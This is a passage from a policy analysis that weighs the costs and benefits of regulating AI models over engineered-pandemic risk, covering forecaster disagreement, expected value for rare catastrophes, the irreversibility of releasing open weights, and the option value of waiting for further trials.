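Forecasters' answers also depend less than they should on the size of the event. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts answers from a forecasting tournament into yearly risks of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people. The experts expected that risk to nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, which implies roughly 0.2 percent a year before 2030 and almost 0.4 percent afterwards. The experts in the 2025 survey gave 0.3 percent for an epidemic that kills 100,000. The two groups were made up of different people, but the smaller epidemic should be far more likely than one 800 times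 larger, so at least one group must be badly wrong.

There is some reason to prefer the lower estimates. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the tournament's superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on other questions, generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the biosecurity experts. Superforecasters also came closest to predicting the result of the Cambridge trial, while virologists did worst. But success at predicting how novices perform in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting terrorism.

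The choice between the median and the average can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. The 14,000 yearly deaths in Righetti's scenario are the median of his simulations, but the formula requires the average, which a few very bad outcomes can pull far above the median. His 90 percent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply together, the average would be about 58,000, four times the median. Supporters of a rule can say that ignoring the difference means ignoring the disasters that worry them most. Critics can answer that the extra 44,000 deaths come from the part of the distribution with the least evidence. Both points are sound, so analysts should report both the median and the average.

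### Very rare, very large losses

The rule in the worked example would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.3 percent to 0.285 percent, preventing about one catastrophe every 6,700 years. A government would see the costs every year but almost certainly never see the benefit, even if the rule was worth having. Officials would therefore have to judge the rule by indirect signs, such as whether trained testers found it harder to get dangerous help.

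Some people think expected value gives too little weight to such losses. Households pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because a fire could ruin them, and a society might reasonably do the same to avoid a pandemic. By that reasoning, a rule with an expected benefit of $1.5 billion a year could be worth somewhat more than that.

Taken too far, the same reasoning can justify almost anything. At $8.75 million per life, the death of everyone on Earth would count as a loss of about $70,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would add $70 billion in expected harm, more than twice the $30 billion in the worked example. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, which would add only $70 million. A critic could as easily imagine a tiny chance that a restricted model would have found a drug to stop a natural plague. The formula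 is most useful for losses that resemble past pandemics, because we have some evidence of their size.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a government that wrongly allows the release can't correct the mistake. When a choice is irreversible, waiting can be better even if going ahead now looks worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open release would be worth $1 billion a year to researchers for five years, after which the model would be obsolete. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause $8 billion of expected harm a year over the same period. Releasing it now has an expected value of $1 billion, which is $5 billion of benefit minus $4 billion of expected harm. But if a year of testing could settle whether the model was dangerous, the developer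 could wait and release it only if it was safe. That would have an expected value of $3.6 billion, which is a 90 percent chance of four years of benefit at $1 billion a year.

The wait is valuable only because of what the tests reveal. If nobody learned anything during the year, the expected value of a release would drop to $800 million, so a delay without a plan for using the time would only add costs. However, the delay might cost less than the calculation assumes, because researchers could use the model through the developer's servers during the tests.

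Deaths from delayed medicines are as irreversible as deaths in a pandemic, so critics can fairly object when supporters of a rule treat only one side's harms as permanent. The two harms differ in whether people can stop them once they notice. A legislature that learns its rule is delaying drugs can repeal it and prevent further deaths, but if an open model turns out to be dangerous, the legislature can only try to limit the damage, for example by tightening DNA screening.

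Repeal can take a long time, though. The American select-agent rules have lasted more than twenty years. Governments eased or ended other restrictions within about three years, including the strictest controls on gene splicing, the pause on risky virus research, the 2023 order on AI and Germany's law on genetic engineering. Of these, only the select-agent rules and the German law were statutes, which suggests that agency rules and executive orders are easier to undo. Governments have pulled back sooner than critics of early regulation tend to assume, but three years is still a long time for a small laboratory or a patient to wait.

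### Acting early or waiting

A government can also wait for better evidence before deciding on the rule itself. For example, if a repeat of the Cambridge trial showed a fivefold uplift, with 25 percent of novices succeeding instead of 5 percent, the median risk estimate in the second Forecasting Research Institute survey would rise to 0.7 percent a year.

A rule might cost $2 billion a year, with the other inputs as in the worked example. If a new trial has a one-in-five chance of finding that large effect, and p is otherwise 0.2 percent, the average p is 0.3 percent. The rule's expected benefit is then $1.5 billion a year, so the government should reject it. But if the government ran the trial first and adopted the rule only after a large effect, the rule's benefit would be $3.5 billion a year, which is $1.5 billion more than its cost. With a one-in-five chance of that result, the option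 to adopt the rule is worth an average of $300 million a year, while the trial might cost $9 million. Forecasters would probably think one in five too high, since they expected only 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Even at one in fifty, the trial would pay for itself within a year.

But the trial would take a year or more, and new models would come out during it. Supporters of early action can point out that experts expected AI to match top virologists after 2030 and were wrong by at least five years. A government that waits for clear evidence may get it only after someone has published a model's weights. The best reply is that the milestone came early but estimates of the risk hardly moved, so the experts were wrong about what it meant as well as when it would come. A law triggered by that milestone in 2025 would have imposed costs over a result that forecasters no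 longer found very alarming.

Critics can also cite ITIF's warning that early rules may address the wrong danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the studies then available as early and often speculative. A consensus built on such studies can change quickly in either direction.

Supporters can answer that waiting could lead to harsher rules, because an attack involving an AI model could prompt Congress to pass harsh laws in a hurry, as the anthrax letters did in 2001. A modest rule adopted calmly beforehand might prevent such laws. This argument depends on the modest rule either preventing an attack or satisfying the public after one, and a rule that removes 5 percent of the risk is unlikely to prevent an attack.

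Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to compulsory seat belts, which made driving safer without banning cars. He also says that governments should weigh the danger against other threats to public health, which is a harder test for a rule than breaking even. If $1.5 billion spent on preparing for natural pandemics would save 1,500 lives, a rule that saved 171 for the same money would be a poor choice. But much of a rule's cost would fall on AI companies, which would not otherwise have spent the money on public health.

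One compromise is a law that expires after, say, three years unless the legislature renews it based on new trials. If a rule costing $1 billion a year proved useless and lapsed, the total cost would be $3 billion instead of growing indefinitely. But legislators may renew a bad rule out of habit or let a good one lapse during an unrelated dispute. Even a lapse of a few weeks would give a developer time to publish a model that nobody could then withdraw.
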